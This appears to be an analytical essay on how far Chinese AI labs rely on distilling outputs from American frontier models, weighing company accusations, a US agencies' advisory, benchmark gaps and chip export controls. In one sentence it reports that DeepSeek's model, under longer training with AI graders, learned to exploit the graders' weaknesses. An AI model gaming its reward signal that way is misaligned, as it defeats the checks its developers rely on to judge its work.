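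Some evidence suggests that a developer can train a strong reasoning model without a teacher. In June 2026 Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that it trained "without distillation from third-party models", according to Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine*. Microsoft reports that the model scored 95.9% on AIME 2025 and matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a demanding software test. Millidge doubts that Microsoft could have removed every AI-written reasoning trace from its training data, since the web is now full of them. Microsoft also has abundant chips, so its success is weak evidence of what a company short of compute could do without a teacher. The savings that matter for the controls are those of a company short of compute.

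Ben Thompson, by contrast, argued in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* in July 2026 that the growth of reinforcement learning had increased the advantage from distillation over the previous year. He wrote that Chinese companies can use frontier models as teachers instead of building practice environments from scratch, which lets them improve quickly at much lower cost. He also thinks it is a mistake to credit distillation with all of their success.

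CNAS explains that a teacher could help at this stage by grading the student's work. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether a model has translated a whole codebase into another programming language with every feature intact takes a very capable grader. CNAS also argues that the cold start has lasting effects. A student that has imitated good solutions can solve more practice problems, so it learns from harder ones and develops better strategies.

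*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) shows that grading through an API can work. In its experiment, a student model with 4 billion parameters made eight attempts at each maths problem. The teacher compared them with four answers of its own, wrote a list of weighted criteria, and marked each attempt against the list without knowing which model had written the attempt. The marks served as rewards. With GPT-5.2 as a teacher that returned only text, the student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 24% to 65%. With an Alibaba model as teacher, grading added 39 points, compared with 2.5 for plain imitation.

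The size of the gain calls for some caution. Hong and colleagues started with the student's built-in reasoning mode switched off, so training may partly have restored skills it already had. Their main comparisons are with other ways of using a teacher, not with ordinary reinforcement learning using an answer key, which is usually available in maths. Still, the result is evidence against any claim that teachers are useful only for imitation.

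Lambert replied to Thompson that grading during reinforcement learning is "messy" and that Chinese companies could not afford the strongest models for it. On a rough calculation, the cost seems to depend on the task. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on about 5.3 million attempts. If each ran to 8,800 tokens, R1's average on contest maths, a grader would have to read 47 billion tokens. At $5 per million tokens, Thompson's figure for OpenAI's Sol, that would cost about $230,000, slightly more than the $202,000 that DeepSeek reported for the whole R1-Zero run. A large company could easily pay that. But an agent's attempt at a long software task might run to 10 million tokens. Grading one such attempt would cost $50, and grading 5.3 million would cost more than $250 million.

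Lambert and Millidge have the better case in maths and in coding tasks with automatic tests, where a developer can reward correct answers without a teacher, while Thompson and CNAS do for tasks without such tests. DeepSeek had no automatic test for general questions when it trained R1, so it used AI graders. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model learned to exploit the graders' weaknesses. A stronger American grader would probably be harder to fool, but it costs the most to use on long tasks, which may also be the tasks that most need it.

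As for policy, Lambert thinks that restricting chip sales would do far more than trying to restrict distillation.

### The experiment that outsiders cannot run

The most direct way to measure the gain from distillation would be to train the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with distilled data and once without. According to CNAS, outside analysts cannot do this because they lack the developer's baseline model, its private training data, and the distilled data, which are scattered across the American companies that hosted the teacher models. Training runs at a realistic scale would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars today, and more than $1 billion by 2027.

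CNAS perhaps overstates two of these obstacles. Alibaba has published base models, which let DeepSeek run its comparison on Qwen. A test confined to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could also start both versions from one base model and avoid a second pretraining run. The missing data are a much harder problem, because only the companies that collected them know what they kept and how they used it. CNAS also warns that the answer might soon be out of date. Analysts who measure a teacher's value as a grader on problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve may learn little about its value on problems that take 10 million.

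CNAS recommends using smaller controlled experiments as reference points and looking more closely at the resellers who supply access and at what Chinese developers say about distillation. It doesn't think analysts can work out how much distillation helped from benchmark scores. Chinese models come close to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and trail further behind on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. That could be because technical skills are easier to copy, or because Chinese companies with limited resources chose to work on the skills that customers pay for.

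## What the record of Chinese labs shows

Only the Chinese companies know how they used the answers they collected from American models. But the American companies can see part of the collecting, and in February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both accused DeepSeek of it.

In a memo to a House committee on 12 February, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and written code to gather outputs for distillation. OpenAI described this as part of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' capabilities, according to Taipei Times. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to The News. The accusation was firmer than in January 2025, when OpenAI was still reviewing indications of distillation. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a think-tank brief, goes too far in treating the memo as a sign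 that China relies on distillation to get around the chip controls. Evidence that employees collected outputs doesn't establish how much the outputs improved DeepSeek's models.

### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic published figures for three companies on 23 February. In June it also accused Alibaba in a letter to senators, which Reuters saw and reported. The table lists Anthropic's counts beside each company's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

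| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Best ECI score by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June 2026) | 156.4 (Qwen 3.8 Max) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 147.8 (MiniMax-M3) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 157.3 (Kimi K3) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 155.2 (V4 Pro, August version) |

DeepSeek, the company that made the distillation objection famous, accounts for about 0.3% of the total. Its 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to train the small models it distilled from R1. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria to produce rewards for reinforcement learning. But 150,000 grades would have covered less than 3% of the attempts in R1-Zero's training. Lambert thinks DeepSeek probably used this small sample to start off an internal model or run a minor experiment.

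The counts also don't match the companies' results. MiniMax collected nearly 90 times as much as DeepSeek, but its best model scores seven points lower. The companies differ in money, chips and staff, so this is weak evidence against the view that distillation decides which Chinese company does well.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently thought the newest model was worth distilling, although Lambert doubts that the strongest models make the best teachers.

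*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Washington think tank SCSP, treats all these figures as unverified allegations. The figures are minimums for different periods. They cover only Claude, so DeepSeek may have taken far more from OpenAI.

### The American agencies' advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI made a much bigger claim in September 2026. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) of running such campaigns, and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy.

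They infer this from the campaigns' sophistication and scale, which they put at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges. But a company can collect a lot of data and gain little from it, so volume alone doesn't justify the word "core".

Some details in the agencies' account are wrong, or at least badly muddled. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and by Epoch AI's release dates, at least eight of the 12 came out later. Two of them, GPT-5 (7 August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September 2025), even came out after the period the agencies give.

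On a charitable reading, the agencies meant later versions. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.1 on 21 August. The May version of R1 could have been trained on outputs from Claude 3.7, which came out in February. Sonnet 4.5 launched on 29 September, so DeepSeek could not have used outputs collected after the launch to train any model it had already released, but it could have used them for V3.2, which came out in December. The agencies probably treated several generations of DeepSeek's models as one.

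The mistake matters because the objection began with the original R1. The list doesn't include o1, the reasoning model that R1 matched and the most obvious teacher for it. The advisory therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence about how DeepSeek built the original R1.

The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. Fable 5 was not freely available for all of that time, since eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates a restriction on it to 12 June. Lambert concludes that training on Fable 5's outputs probably had no effect on K3, though it could help later models.

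The agencies' claim is possible, since Moonshot could have added some Fable data near the end, but five weeks leaves little time for the filtering and reinforcement learning that normally follow fine-tuning. Moonshot may well have collected the data and kept it for its next model. The agencies may also have evidence they can't publish. But some of the checkable dates in their advisory are wrong, and the public has to take the "core" claim on trust.

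### How the gap has moved

Reading by eye from Epoch AI's chart, SCSP estimated the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 26 ECI points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The first figure means little, because the best Chinese model on the index in early September 2023 had only 13 billion parameters. Alibaba released a better one on 24 September, and the gap fell to about 14 points.

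The next table uses Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. The last column estimates how long before each date the best American models reached the Chinese model's score, assuming steady progress between American releases.

| End of | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | 10 | 5 |
| January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 3 | 3 |
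| April 2025 | o3, 147.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 7 | 6 |
| July 2025 | o3-pro, 147.5 | Qwen3 Thinking, 144.8 | 3 | 4 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 146.1 | 7 | 8 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | 11 | 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5 | 5 |

The November 2025 gap is 7 points in Epoch AI's current data but was about 9 in an older version, which put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and Kimi K2 Thinking at 145.1. The gap probably changed because Epoch AI revises its scores as new results come in. The July 2026 gap is also uncertain because Epoch AI's 90% ranges for the two models overlap slightly, with K3's running up to 159.7 and Fable 5's starting at 159.3.

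The gap in points was widest in April 2026, but the lag in months was longer in November 2025, because American models improved unusually fast in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's own estimate, based on data up to the end of 2025, is that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, puts K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. The same analysis asks how long Chinese companies will take to match the best American model of the day, which is a different question. Projecting Moonshot's trend forward, it estimates that the company will match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, nearly nine months after Anthropic announced that model.

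These figures allow a rough test of Amodei's forecast that the "crossover point" behind R1 would soon pass as companies spent more on reasoning training. The gap did more than double by April 2025, but Alibaba closed it again by July. It then widened for nine months before K3 halved it.

Amodei was right that a lag as short as R1's would not last. The lag was longer at every later date in the table, but only by about one month in July 2025 and about two months a year later. That is a small return on the enormous growth in American spending. The scores can't show whether he was right about the cause, and they don't test his larger forecast, about AI that needs millions of chips.

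The index covers only models that outsiders can test, so it may understate the American lead. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government temporarily put export controls on Mythos and Fable and at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back stronger models when K3 appeared.

### How much the choice of test matters

K3 undermined Washington's assumption about how far China lagged in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that policymakers had relied on estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. According to Fortune, analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027.

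Some measures suggest that China has almost caught up with the US. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's research arm put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. Stanford's AI Index had already put the American lead at 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). But on Epoch AI's index, the gap that month was about 10 points, close to its widest in two years.

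K3's results are just as uneven. It beat Fable 5 and every other model on a test of website code that ranks models by human preference. The Decoder reports that K3 scored about 39% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some American models scored close to 90%.

Chinese models look weaker in the newest comparison. On 28 October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index so that 60% of the weight fell on tests that were private or had hidden answers. The gap between the best downloadable model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (Yang 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

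Developers can tune a model to public tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of downloadable models do this more aggressively. Tuning may explain only part of the change, because Artificial Analysis also gave more weight to long practical tasks. In either case, the near-parity of mid-2026 was partly a result of which tests were used. Chinese labs had caught up less than the scores suggested, which leaves less for distillation to explain.

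### Rival explanations for the catch-up

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to the November report in AsiaOne. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in its own version. SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, acknowledges Chinese engineering gains and says that benchmark scores alone can't separate those gains from the effects of distillation.

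Chinese engineering must account for some of the progress. K3 beat Fable 5 at website code, which it could hardly have done by imitating Fable 5 alone. scaling01 notes that followers also have an easier job because the leaders have already found out which directions work. scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for a sudden acceleration in Chinese scores, and found one between August and October 2025. But scaling01 has little confidence in the method, and the agencies date the first campaigns to late 2024.

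The third explanation is that Chinese companies have had more chips than the controls were meant to allow. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, so its pretraining must have needed a lot of compute. Companies bought some chips legally and smuggled others, and they could also rent Nvidia's best chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre. This access makes the controls look weaker, but it isn't evidence that a company can do without chips.

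### Two restrictions at once

Until November 2026 the United States mainly restricted where chips could go, which left Chinese companies free to use the same chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November imposes licensing requirements meant to keep Chinese companies from using large amounts of compute from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had also improved their defences against distillation. Two Chinese companies therefore faced pressure on their access to both chips and the teacher models used for distillation, which is the closest thing to a natural experiment so far.

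In its 26 November report, carried by The Business Times, Reuters described the effects. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.AI had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely.

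If distillation could replace chips, Moonshot would have little reason to expect such a delay. Z.AI's trouble is evidence that teacher models matter too, and against Millidge's view that losing American models would hardly slow Chinese companies. Both companies were apparently using both answers from American models and American chips, and losing either one sets a company back.

But the evidence is thin. The claim about safeguards comes from one anonymous person, who called them only part of the cause. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.AI's previous releases, and a jump of that size could delay any company. Z.AI still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says it performs as well as models three or four times its size. However, a Chinese company gains little from admitting that it depended on copying, which makes the account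 somewhat more believable.

Moonshot forecast this figure within days of the rule, assuming a complete loss of overseas compute. Some companies may get licences or find other suppliers, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has reason to exaggerate the harm. But the best American models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. If the forecast is right, an extra six months between releases would let them pull a further 7 points ahead before each new Moonshot model, which is more than the whole 5-point gap in July.

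Changes in the market for rented chips hint that the rule is having an effect. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November.
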